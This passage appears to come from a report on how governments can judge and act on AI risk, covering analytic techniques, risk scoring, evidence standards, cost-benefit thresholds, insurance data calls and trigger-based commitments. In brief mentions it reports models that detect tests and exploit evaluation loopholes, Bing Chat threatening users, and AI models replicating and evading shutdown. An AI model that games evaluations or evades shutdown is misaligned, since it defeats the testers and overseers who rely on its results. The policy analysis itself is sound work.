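Only 36% of the trained analysts chose the correct answer, compared with 33% of the untrained ones and the 25% expected from guessing. The method has no step for considering base rates, such as the population shares, and only 12% of the trained group used them, compared with 52% of the untrained group.

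Training made analysts more likely to notice all 12 pieces of evidence and to take account of how informative each one was. Sixty per cent of trained analysts checked whether their conclusion would survive a change in assumptions, compared with 4% of untrained analysts. However, nine of the 25 trained analysts reached a conclusion that did not match their own table, while the conclusion always matched among the 16 untrained analysts whose working allowed the comparison. This is a serious problem for using the method to provide transparency, because an official who audited one of those nine tables would be checking reasoning that the analyst had not followed.

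This was one artificial task with inexperienced analysts, who had averaged 14 months in the job. But other trials are not much more encouraging. *Effects of task structure and confirmation bias in alternative hypotheses evaluation* (Dhami, Belton and colleagues, 2024) describes a trial with 191 law students in which the method made no difference to how they judged a suspect's guilt. In the paper's own experiment with 161 university students and staff, the standard table did not reduce confirmation bias, but a version with the hypotheses in rows did. Most of the 62 Dutch military analysts tested for the paper did not show the bias.

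Some simpler methods have done better. When Mandel and colleagues made each analyst's probabilities internally consistent and then averaged them across analysts, the error fell by 61%, but this does not reveal the analysts' reasoning. In *Instruction in information structuring improves Bayesian judgment in intelligence analysts* (Mandel, 2015), 43 analysts gave more coherent probabilities after brief instruction in how to organise the information. They were tested immediately afterwards, so the study does not show whether the improvement lasted. An analyst of AI risk could keep Heuer's list of rival explanations but replace the scores with a prior probability for each explanation and the probability of the evidence if that explanation were true. Two readers of the same safety test could then compare their tables to see exactly where they disagree.

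### Replacing ratings with observable facts

Companies usually assess an AI system by rating the likelihood and impact of each risk from 1 to 5. Murphy and Matthews (2026) argue in *Making AI Risk Assessment More Objective* that such assessments fail because the ratings depend on intuition, which tends towards optimism. The first rating suggested influences the rest. Teams also have a reason to keep ratings low, because a high one may delay a launch or require spending on safeguards. Technical staff may know little about risk management, and the executives who make the decisions may not understand the technology.

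Murphy and Matthews propose 64 factors that an assessor can document, such as the number of users, the sensitivity of the data and whether anyone has tested for bias. Each relevant factor adds a point to a rating that starts at 1. A system with many users and data that are both sensitive and valuable would score at least 4 for the impact of a data leak. An executive can then ask for proof of each factor, which is impossible when the assessor reports only the rating.

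But judgement returns in the final formula:

risk score = likelihood × impact × (1 − control effectiveness / 5)

A risk with a likelihood of 4 and an impact of 5 scores 8 if the assessor rates the safeguards 3 out of 5. The score falls to 4 if the safeguards are rated 4, and to zero if they are rated 5, however bad a failure would be. A team eager to launch could therefore reduce a risk's score to zero by giving its own safeguards the top rating. Murphy and Matthews acknowledge that their framework still needs testing in real organisations.

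### Committing to predictions and methods

An analyst who files a prediction or an analysis plan in advance can't quietly choose a more convenient one after seeing the result. Readers can compare the plan with the final report and ask about any differences.

Medicine has the longest experience with registering study plans in advance. Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin found that 17 of 30 large American heart-disease trials published before 2000 reported a significant benefit, compared with only 2 of 25 published later, after researchers had begun to register their plans. Other things changed over those years, so registration may not explain the whole drop. In psychology, Anne Scheel and her colleagues reported in 2021 that 44% of studies whose plans a journal had reviewed in advance confirmed their first hypothesis, compared with 96% of ordinary papers. Researchers may use advance review for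 riskier ideas, but that is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

An analyst's plan exposes later changes to the analysis only if someone compares it with the report. Ben Goldacre and his colleagues checked 67 trials in five leading medical journals and found that 58 had misreported their planned outcomes, which few of the journals' readers would have noticed.

For AI, the most useful commitment may be to an interpretation of a safety test, with each analyst writing down beforehand how a perfect score and a poor score would change their estimate of the danger. This would expose anyone who would become more worried whatever the score. Commitments also make forecasts easier to score. *Aligning Forecasting Methods to Support Intelligence Community Analytic Tradecraft* (Stebbins, Dictus and Gistaro, 2026) recommends that intelligence agencies coordinate forecasting with their structured techniques,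 which could finally give them data on whether the techniques improve accuracy.

### Giving several teams the same data

A single team's report shows only one way of getting from the data to a conclusion. If several teams analyse the same data independently, readers can see how much the conclusion depends on choices that a competent analyst could have made differently.

In a 2018 study by Raphael Silberzahn and colleagues, 29 teams used the same records to test whether football referees give more red cards to players with darker skin. Twenty teams found a statistically significant effect and nine did not. Their estimates of darker-skinned players' odds of a red card ranged from slightly lower than those of lighter-skinned players to almost three times as high. Neither the analysts' prior beliefs nor their expertise readily explained the differences. Wide variation between teams is therefore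 not in itself a sign of motivated reasoning, and the immigration experiment described earlier shows how hard it is to prove that ideology caused any of the variation.

The practice is expensive, and it can't correct an error in the data that all the teams use. But publishing data allows a cheaper version. METR released its results on time horizons, and outsiders who reanalysed them showed that the estimated growth rate is more reliable than the estimates in hours. Outsiders can't reanalyse the evidence that Anthropic redacted from METR's report on its research.

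### Disclosing money and employment

A disclosure statement lists who paid for the work, who employs the authors and what they own. Readers can then look for one-sided choices and discount claims they can't check. In experiments, people often do neither very well.

In 2005, Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore asked people to guess the value of coins in a jar with help from advisers who had seen it more closely. Some advisers earned more if the guess was too high. Those who had to disclose this incentive gave even higher figures, by about $4 a jar, than those who kept it secret, and the guessers did not discount the advice enough to make up for it. The advisers who disclosed may have felt that the warning entitled them to exaggerate, or may have wanted to offset the discount they expected.

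Later experiments by Sunita Sah, Loewenstein and Cain found that people who heard an adviser admit a conflict of interest trusted the advice less but felt more pressure to follow it, since refusing would imply that the adviser was corrupt. The pressure eased if they could decide in private or learned about the conflict from someone else. A minister should therefore receive an adviser's declaration in writing from an official before the meeting.

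Disclosure may also lead readers to discount good and bad work alike. In a 2012 study by Aaron Kesselheim and his colleagues, 269 American doctors read summaries of invented drug trials. They trusted a trial less when told that a drug company had paid for it, whether its methods were strong or weak. Leslie John and her colleagues found the opposite problem at a medical journal, where showing reviewers the authors' conflict-of-interest statements hardly changed how the reviewers rated papers. Disclosure is still worth requiring, because without it nobody can look for patterns across many reports.

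### Whose evidence reaches American regulators

Affiliations reveal patterns in the evidence organisations send to government. When an American agency proposes a rule, it generally has to invite public comments and consider them. In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) analysed 2,664 comments on 40 AI-related proposals and requests for information from ten federal agencies. They used language models to extract and help classify the sources each comment cited. They left out more than 10,000 comments that were under two pages long, most of them from individuals, so the results mainly describe organisations.

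The table compares how many sources each group cited with the number in a business comment of the same length:

| Commenter | Citations compared with business |
|---|---|
| University | 2.4 times |
| Civil society organisation | 2.3 times |
| Government body | 2.2 times |
| Trade association or coalition | 1.7 times |
| Individual | 0.6 times |

Universities cited research articles at about eight times the rate of businesses, which mostly cited websites. Trade associations cited more legal and government sources than businesses did. About 42% of the research citations in all comments were to preprints, papers that had not yet gone through peer review. This share did not differ reliably between the groups.

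Tran and colleagues found that businesses did not cite their own work more than other commenters did. They had expected a difference, as an earlier study had found one for the food industry. More than half of all commenters cited their own organisation at least once, but 38 of the 779 produced 55% of these self-citations, and those 38 included universities and campaign groups as well as companies. A regulator worried about one-sided evidence should therefore look at individual organisations instead of distrusting a whole sector.

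Tran and colleagues borrow two roles from the political scientist Roger Pielke. An issue advocate uses evidence to narrow the choice to a favoured policy, while an honest broker uses it to widen the range of options. They classify businesses as issue advocates because businesses cite little, and civil society organisations as honest brokers because these organisations cite many kinds of source.

The citation counts are good evidence of who supplies references, but they can't show whether a commenter is a broker or an advocate. Tran and colleagues did not record which policies each commenter favoured or how they used their sources, and a campaign group can cite 80 studies in support of a single policy. A company that cites nothing may be reporting facts about its own systems that no journal has published. To tell a broker from an advocate, a regulator would have to check whether the comment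 fairly describes any option its author opposes. Tran and colleagues also could not measure whether any of this evidence influenced a rule.

### A one-sentence verdict, rewritten

Suppose the health minister sends back the sentence "AI-driven attacks on hospitals are under control" and asks for an assessment that others can check. In this invented example, the adviser replies:

| Part | What the adviser writes |
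|---|---|
| Judgement | It is likely (65%) that cyberattacks will force no more than ten hospitals to cancel operations for a week or longer in 2027. Six had to do so in 2026. |
| Confidence | Low. Comparable records go back only one year, and no trial has measured how much the newest AI models help criminals. |
| First premise | At least 80% of hospitals install urgent repairs within 14 days. I think this 75% likely. My forecast is 75% if it is true and 35% if it is false. |
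| Second premise | Criminals will not obtain the strongest hacking models without safeguards in 2027. I have only the companies' assurances for this. |
| Conditions for revision | An audit in March finds that fewer than 80% of hospitals meet the 14-day limit, or a freely available model breaks into a secured test network without help. |
| Interests | My unit runs the programme that helps hospitals install repairs. |

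"Under control", as defined here, can include ten hospitals cancelling operations, which the minister may consider far too many. The forecast follows from the first premise, since 0.75 × 75% + 0.25 × 35% = 65%. A hospital manager who has seen how old the software is might think that premise only 40% likely, which would lower the forecast to 51% if nothing else changed, from "likely" to "roughly even" on the US scale. The manager and the analyst can then see that they disagree about how quickly hospitals install repairs, and they need not argue about whether AI is dangerous.

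The audit could settle that disagreement by spring. It can't test the second premise, so the minister might ask an independent body to examine the companies' safeguards. Because the adviser's unit runs the repair programme, someone outside that unit should carry out the audit.

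## How should governments act when evidence is thin and analysts disagree?

The health minister can use an audit to find out by spring how quickly hospitals repair their software. Few decisions about AI can be tested so easily, and waiting for evidence is also a decision. Bengio and colleagues describe an evidence dilemma in which a government that acts too early may entrench measures that don't work, while one that waits for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm.

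California faced this dilemma in September 2024, when Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a bill on the safety of the most advanced models, and asked a group of academics for advice. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) answered that the state needs an approach even though experts disagree about how likely severe harms are, because early choices are hard to reverse. Early decisions about how to build and govern the internet, for example, shaped how it developed. Bommasani and colleagues would let policymakers use predictions, simulations and the history of other industries as evidence, as well as harms that have already happened. They also want the state to "trust but verify" by requiring companies to publish information about their systems and letting outsiders check it.

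The policy writer Dean Ball draws the opposite conclusion from the same observation. According to *Dean Ball on how AI is a huge deal*, a summary of his views, he thinks premature rules are also hard to reverse and could bring about the outcomes they were meant to prevent. Both arguments are sound. A hospital will struggle to replace an unsafe model once its records system is built around it, and a legislature will struggle to replace an agency built around a mistaken idea of the danger. Governments should therefore consider which mistake would be harder to undo. A legislature can repeal a reporting requirement quickly, but a licensing system is harder to remove because it soon has its own staff, as well as licensed companies that want to keep it. Ball opposed SB 1047 but supports its successor, SB 53, which relies mainly on disclosure.

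### How strong must the evidence be?

In a 2024 statement on the website of Stanford RegLab, a university policy laboratory, seventeen researchers wrote that the evidence of risks should meet a high standard if policymakers pursue "highly committal policy". They reasoned that major laws may do more harm than good if legislators don't clearly understand the danger.

Several of the signatories have since adopted a more flexible test, asking for evidence that is credible and actionable. Evidence is credible if its methods stand up to scrutiny, and actionable if it points to something a government could usefully do. A study showing that AI writes convincing scam emails may be credible but of little use to a ministry, since people could already write them without AI. A study of marginal risk, meaning the harm that AI adds to what criminals could already do with a search engine, would help the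 ministry decide whether it needs a new law or better enforcement of an old one. The standard of proof also varies by field. Medicine often insists on randomised trials, but Bommasani and several other signatories wrote in the California report that the science of AI is too immature for that, and that governments should interpret evidence more broadly.

Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, object that requiring strong evidence before acting can prevent governments from getting that evidence. AI companies hold much of it and choose what to release, so a government that simply waits will not learn much. When Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some of its users in 2023, the company fixed the problem but never published a report on what had gone wrong. Lawyers commonly advise companies not to put dangers in writing, since an opposing lawyer could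 later show the document to a jury.

They also compare calls for more evidence with earlier campaigns by industries that wanted to avoid regulation. In 1965 a cancer doctor told the US Congress to take no action on tobacco without reasonably positive evidence. In 1990 the physicist Fred Singer argued that climate science was too uncertain to justify drastic action. S. J. Green, a former research head at British American Tobacco who had helped run such a campaign, later called the demand for scientific proof "a formula for inaction and delay".

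These cases show that an industry can use the language of science to stall, but not how often it does. Casper and colleagues chose disputes in which the warnings proved right. To judge how much suspicion a call for more evidence deserves, they would also have to count the warnings that proved wrong. They point out that five of the Stanford statement's seventeen authors, including a vice-president at Meta and co-founders of several AI firms, had company ties that the statement did not disclose. It should have disclosed them, but they don't show that the statement is wrong.

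Casper and colleagues usefully distinguish two kinds of rule. Substantive regulation limits what developers may do with AI, much as a ban on an ingredient limits what a food company may sell. Process regulation governs how developers do their work, much as a food company may be required to print nutrition facts. Casper and colleagues accept that weak evidence can be a good reason to postpone substantive regulation, but they think it is a reason to adopt process regulation sooner, because process rules produce the missing evidence.

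"Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy" proposes fifteen goals, none of which depends on a view about which risks are real. The first is a government institute to study AI. Nine would make developers document their most advanced systems, including how they assess risks, whether outsiders have also assessed them, how they secure the models and how they could shut them down. The other five would give the public and regulators access to those documents, let courts compare a company's precautions with its competitors', require labels on AI-generated content, protect whistleblowers and require prompt reporting of incidents. By the paper's count, European Union law fully met nine of the fifteen goals in February 2025, while Britain and the United States each met one.

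Casper and colleagues think some process rules, such as requiring developers to register large models, have almost no downside. That is plausible for registration, but complying with all fifteen duties would cost more, and the burden would be greatest for small companies. Companies might also fill the documents with harmless generalities. Casper and colleagues expect scrutiny by courts and the public to discourage this, but they cite no test of the fifteen duties together.

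The two camps agree on more than their rhetoric suggests. The Stanford statement also recommends more transparency and better monitoring of harm after release. Casper and colleagues object that its milestones toward those goals are too vague to be useful, and they want regulators to require what it only recommends. The camps still disagree about how much evidence should justify expensive limits on AI itself.

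Ajeya Cotra, the forecaster whose time-horizon predictions held up fairly well, sympathises with both camps. *Science and speculation* (Cotra, 2026) compares science to a court, which excludes rumours about a defendant even when they are informative. Such rules make science slow. Svante Arrhenius estimated in 1896 how much human emissions of carbon dioxide would warm the planet, but the first IPCC report came 94 years later. The rules also let people with very different priors agree on the same facts, and they work even when researchers have biases and conflicts of interest. Cotra worries about existential risk from AI, but thinks that loosening these standards across the board would be more likely to lead to vaccine bans than to careful AI regulation.

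In AI, however, Cotra thinks the same caution has a serious chance of getting people killed. The best evidence came from a randomised trial by METR, which found that the AI tools of early 2025 seemed to make experienced programmers slightly slower. When METR tried to repeat the trial with tools from later that year, the method no longer worked, because participants dropped out or changed what they worked on to avoid having to do their normal tasks without AI.

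Cotra hopes that researchers can still reach a consensus strong enough to support serious technical standards, partly because rapid progress gives them so much to study. A reader rightly asked how likely this was. Waiting for that consensus may be sensible if the chance is 80%, but if it is 10%, governments need some way to decide without it.

### The probability at which a measure pays

A simple rule from cost-benefit analysis ties the strength of evidence a government needs to the cost of what it proposes. A measure is worth taking if:

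probability of the loss × size of the loss × share of the risk removed > cost of the measure

Suppose a $1 billion programme would remove 10% of the risk of a disaster that costs $1 trillion. Ten per cent of the loss is $100 billion, so the programme pays for itself if the probability of the disaster is above 1%. Four analysts who agree on everything except that probability would reach these verdicts:

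| Probability of the disaster | Expected saving | Verdict on a $1 billion cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | $0.1 billion | Oppose |
| 1% | $1 billion | Indifferent |
| 5% | $5 billion | Support |
| 25% | $25 billion | Support |

The first and last analysts disagree by a factor of 250, but all four would support the programme if it cost $50 million and oppose it if it cost $30 billion. Their disagreement affects the decision only if the cost is between $100 million and $25 billion. Even then, the official only needs to know whether the probability is above or below the break-even point, which is easier than estimating it exactly.

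Analysts may also disagree about how well the programme would work, so knowing an analyst's p(doom) is not enough to predict which policies they will favour. Someone who puts the chance of disaster at 25% but thinks the programme would remove only a thousandth of the risk expects it to save $250 million and should oppose it. A sceptic who puts the chance at 0.5% but thinks the programme would remove half the risk expects it to save $2.5 billion and should support it.

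The rule fails if there is no limit on the size of the loss. An analyst who counts every person who might ever live could value the loss of humanity's future at, say, a trillion trillion dollars. The $1 billion programme would then be worth its cost at a probability of one in a hundred trillion. Nobody can distinguish a probability that small from zero, and a programme that did the exact opposite could probably be justified on equally weak evidence.

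Shulman and Thornley argue that democratic governments cannot base policy on this kind of reasoning, because it would require extreme sacrifices from people alive today. They think governments don't need it, since ordinary cost-benefit analysis already supports spending much more to prevent catastrophes.

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) estimates how much spending would be justified in the United States, counting only people already alive. American agencies value a life at about $10 million when they set safety rules, so removing a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than annual GDP per person. In most of the cases the paper models, spending at least 1% of GDP a year would be justified. The main exceptions combine a low risk with ineffective ways of reducing it.

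Spending 1% of GDP every year for a decade would cost about $8,500 per person. If a life is valued at $10 million, the threshold rule says this is worthwhile if it lowers the risk of death by at least 0.085 percentage points. Someone who puts the risk at 1% should therefore support the spending only if they believe it would remove at least a twelfth or so of that risk. At a risk of 25%, it would need to remove only about 1/300. A sceptic who puts the risk at 0.1% would have to believe the spending would remove 85% of it, and could reasonably refuse to support it.

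The paper's larger figures need more caution. In its main example, half of a 1% risk is avoidable, and spending a full year's GDP would remove half of that avoidable part. The model's recommended spending is then 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years, or about $134,000 per person in total. On the same assumptions, this would lower the risk by about a third of a percentage point, which is worth only about $33,000 per person. Jones makes a good case that the stakes are large, but a finance ministry shouldn't use the model to set its budget.

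A measure can also do harm, which the rule must include as a cost. If the $1 billion programme created a 0.1% chance of a different $1 trillion disaster, its expected cost would be $2 billion and the break-even probability would rise from 1% to 2%. Slowing AI down would also delay its benefits. Jones notes the surprising result from earlier work that fairly large risks can be worth taking if AI also reduces mortality.

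In the United States, the harm people raise most often is losing the lead to China. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US slow AI R&D and keep its lead over China?*, argues that the country can slow its research and stay ahead because its main advantage is having about nine times as much AI computing power, not a few months' lead in research. Parrack assumes that a slower pace would make AI safer, so the essay assesses whether slowing would endanger the US lead but not whether it would improve safety.

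Even if everyone agreed on the numbers, they might still disagree about who should accept the risk. A 1% chance of disaster may be worth taking for a company's shareholders but not for people who will never use its products. Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, point out that early risk analyses of nuclear systems established levels of risk that society accepted, while no such levels exist for AI. They want citizens to deliberate about how much harm is acceptable. Those citizens could use the threshold rule to estimate what a policy would cost and save on average, but not to determine whether the people who pay for it are the ones who benefit.

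### Measures that suit several worldviews

Governments can sometimes choose well without agreeing on any probability. In robust decision making, analysts test each measure against several views of the future and look for one that does tolerably well in all of them. One way to compare measures is by regret, which is how much worse a choice turns out than the best available choice for that future. In this invented example, the figures are net results in billions of dollars:

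| | AI is a normal technology | Criminals gain much stronger tools | A developer loses control of a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| No new measure | 0 | −40 | −100 |
| Faster repairs and emergency drills | −1 | −15 | −60 |
| Strict licensing of AI models | −20 | −25 | −50 |

Doing nothing is best if AI proves to be a normal technology, but in the third future it costs $50 billion more than licensing. Licensing has its largest regret in the first future, where it costs $20 billion more than the best choice. The repairs and drills never cost more than $10 billion above the best choice, so a government that wants to keep its largest regret as small as possible would choose them, whatever probabilities its advisers give.

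Emergency planning is a candidate for such a measure. Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025), in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, propose protocols for when people can no longer control an AI system. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, recommends regular exercises for officials and companies to rehearse their response to an AI incident, and a procedure for learning from each real one. Such exercises cost little, and a hospital that has practised working without its computers will cope better with a shutdown, whether the cause is a criminal, an AI agent outside human control or a burst pipe.

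Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, uses an economic model in which a company divides its computing power among customers, research on more capable AI, and safety research, while a regulator limits how much service customers can lose. One of the rules Gan tests moves computing power from customers to safety research, mostly early on. If the probability of catastrophe at full speed is 75%, the rule lowers it to 51%. If it is 25%, the rule lowers it to 14%. Both results are within one percentage point of the best rule tested that also cuts capabilities research, so people with very different estimates of the risk could choose the same rule.

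But both starting points are very high, and the regulator's limit on lost services is fixed in advance. Someone who thinks catastrophe has a 0.1% probability might accept Gan's advice about where to find the computing power and still want to take very little of it. The policy is robust to disagreement about the danger only if people have already agreed on how much loss of services to accept.

Régis, Tiedrich and Bérubé give similar advice in *How can policymakers manage AI risks under uncertainty?*, published on the OECD's AI website on 4 December 2026. They write in their own names, not for the OECD. The article presents a guide that three researchers wrote with support from Mila, an AI institute in Montreal. The guide suggests that governments rely less on predicting probabilities and more on reducing vulnerabilities, limiting how far harm can spread, and keeping the capacity to change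 course. For a health ministry, this might mean replacing old software, separating hospitals' networks so that one malware infection cannot reach them all, and reviewing its AI rules every year. The article adds that the share of firms using AI in OECD countries rose from 8.7% in 2023 to 20.2% in 2025, so AI is spreading whether or not governments have a policy.

The advice suits a government whose experts disagree, and it overlaps with Narayanan and Kapoor's recommendation to build resilience. But a ministry with a limited budget still has to choose between better backups and a larger stock of vaccines, and for that it needs some idea of which disaster is more likely. Resilience also helps only if people survive, so it can do little about extinction.

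A further objection to the whole approach is that the repairs and drills looked robust only under the table's assumption that they would save $40 billion if a developer lost control of a model. If they would save nothing in that case, their worst regret rises to $50 billion and strict licensing becomes the safer choice. People who fear superintelligence often think drills would save nothing. A measure can therefore win broad support because it is cheap and unobjectionable, even though the people most worried about AI think it does nothing about the danger they fear.

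### Buying information first

A government can also pay to learn more before it decides. Information has practical value only if it could change the decision, and the government can calculate that value in the same units as the measure.

Suppose an official considering the same $1 billion programme thinks the probability of the disaster is equally likely to be 0.1% or 5%. The average is 2.55%, so the programme has an expected saving of $2.55 billion and a net benefit of $1.55 billion. Suppose also that a study could reveal which figure is right. If it is 5%, the government goes ahead and gains $4 billion on average. If it is 0.1%, the government drops the programme and loses nothing. The expected gain with the study is half of $4 billion, or $2 billion. This is $450 million more than without the study, so the study is worth up to that amount.

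Waiting for the results reduces the study's value. If the study takes a year and a tenth of the danger falls in that year, the study is worth only $200 million. If half the danger falls in that year, the government does better to start the programme at once and run the study alongside it. An official who is certain that the probability is 5% should pay nothing for the study, because no result would change the decision.

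Process rules, such as requirements for incident reporting and outside testing, are an obvious way for governments to gather evidence about AI. Reports would help a ministry count attacks, and tests would show what the strongest models can do. Either could move an official's risk estimate across the break-even point at which limits on AI become worth their cost. Reporting and testing also cost far less than the limits they might justify or make unnecessary.

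The main objection is that research can become a substitute for action, as it did with tobacco. A government can guard against this by setting a decision date before the study begins and saying what it will do if the results are inconclusive. It should also expect some studies to fail, as METR's second trial did, and avoid relying on a single one.

### Pricing disasters that have not happened

Where records are missing, governments can ask insurers what a disaster would cost. *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* (Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit, 2026) proposes that the US government copy for AI an exercise it already runs for terrorism. After the attacks of September 2001, Congress passed the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act, under which the government shares the losses from very large attacks with insurers. Since 2016, the Treasury has also made a yearly "data call", in which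 it describes an imaginary attack in detail and asks insurers what they would have to pay.

In the 2026 scenario, terrorists hijack a cargo plane full of fuel and explode it over data centres in Virginia, and at about the same time malware disables a large cloud computing provider for up to a week. The Treasury supplies exact coordinates and the kinds of buildings hit. Each insurer works out its losses from damaged property, interrupted business and injured workers, and how much of those losses the government would cover. All but the smallest insurers have had to take part since 2017, and at least 90% of them respond. One modelled attack on nuclear power plants produced losses of more than $240 billion.

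An AI version could replace the hijackers with an AI-driven failure of the financial system. Carpenter and his co-authors argue that the stories alone would help, because people who think through a disaster in detail notice precautions they could take now. The insurers would add expertise in estimating losses, which ordinary war games lack. The terrorism programme costs only $4 million to $7 million a year.

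The data call estimates the size of a loss but not its probability. An official can still use the loss to find the break-even probability. If a $1 billion measure would remove a tenth of the risk of a $240 billion disaster, it is worth its cost when the probability of the disaster is above about 4%. Advisers who cannot agree on a forecast may still agree that the probability is well above or well below that.

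In an earlier paper, *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) go further and propose that underwriters estimate probabilities as well as losses. They worry that analysts of AI cannot even list the events that need probabilities, and that people tend to infer future dangers only from past ones. In their design, one team writes detailed scenarios and another, working independently, estimates how likely and how costly each would be. Keeping the teams apart makes sense, since someone who has spent months imagining a disaster may find it too vivid to judge calmly. But the underwriters would have no more data than anyone else on events that have never occurred, so their probabilities would face the same objections as other forecasts of AI catastrophe.

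Carpenter and his co-authors expect the exercise to calm exaggerated fears, because underwriters would give little weight to implausible disasters. A data call like the Treasury's would not do that, because insurers responding to it must assume that the disaster has happened. A newspaper could then report a loss of hundreds of billions of dollars without saying whether the event was likely. Carpenter and his co-authors also admit that an AI catastrophe might spread across the world and set off others, which would make it much harder to price than one explosion in Virginia.

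Some people take encouragement from the terrorism insurance market, which looked hopeless in late 2001 but now covers the whole country. The government's promise to share the losses probably deserves much of the credit, since the government only began collecting data from insurers fourteen years after the law that made the promise. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (Allen, 2026) describes insurers pulling back from AI risks. *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'* (Zeballos-Roig) reports that Anthropic told prospective investors that insurers may not have the capacity to cover large-scale harm from AI. Insurers that refuse to sell cover could still estimate losses for the Treasury, but their estimates would be less informative than insurance prices because they would not lose money if they were wrong.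 The legal scholar Gabriel Weil would require AI developers to buy liability insurance, so that insurers would risk their own capital on their estimates, provided that any were willing to sell it.

### Commitments with triggers

Analysts who disagree about whether something will happen may still agree on what to do if it does. In an "if-then" commitment, a government or company announces in advance what it will do if it observes a particular thing. Carpenter and Ezell's paper cites a proposal by Holden Karnofsky under which a developer would shut down a model that showed dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to help make a biological weapon. AI companies' published safety frameworks work similarly, requiring stricter safeguards for models that reach stated levels of capability.

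Restrictions that take effect only after a specified finding can appeal to both sides of a divided government because each side expects them to cost a different amount. In the adversarial collaboration, the median sceptic gave a 1% chance, and the concerned group 25%, to a finding by 2030 that AI models could replicate and evade shutdown. If a law would impose $10 billion of restrictions after such a finding and nothing otherwise, the sceptic would expect it to cost $100 million and the concerned participant would expect $2.5 billion. The sceptic expects to give up little, and the concerned participant gets protection in the circumstances that seem most dangerous.

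The agreement may break down once the trigger is met, however, because even then the median sceptic's forecast of catastrophe would rise only to 1%. The restrictions would cost $10 billion, but if they removed a tenth of the risk of a $1 trillion loss, they would be worth only $1 billion to the sceptic. Someone who signed because the trigger seemed remote would then have good reason to back out. A company under competitive pressure has a similar incentive to reinterpret its own thresholds. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Building Trust in AI Is Critical to the Frontier's Future* accepts voluntary commitments as a start but argues that safety will require enforceable standards and independent oversight.

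A trigger may also fail to go off. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so testers could miss a dangerous capability. A trigger based only on test results would then not go off. Governments can add triggers that don't depend on tests, such as a confirmed incident outside the laboratory, though some of the harm will have occurred by then.

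The wording of a commitment needs as much care as the choice of trigger. Both sides could sign "If AI becomes dangerous, we will act" and then argue about whether the Hugging Face break-in counted. A health ministry could instead commit to releasing emergency repair money within 30 days if the national cyber agency confirms that a freely downloadable model has broken into a secured test network without help. The ministry would have to set the money aside now and put the commitment into law so that a later minister could not quietly drop it.
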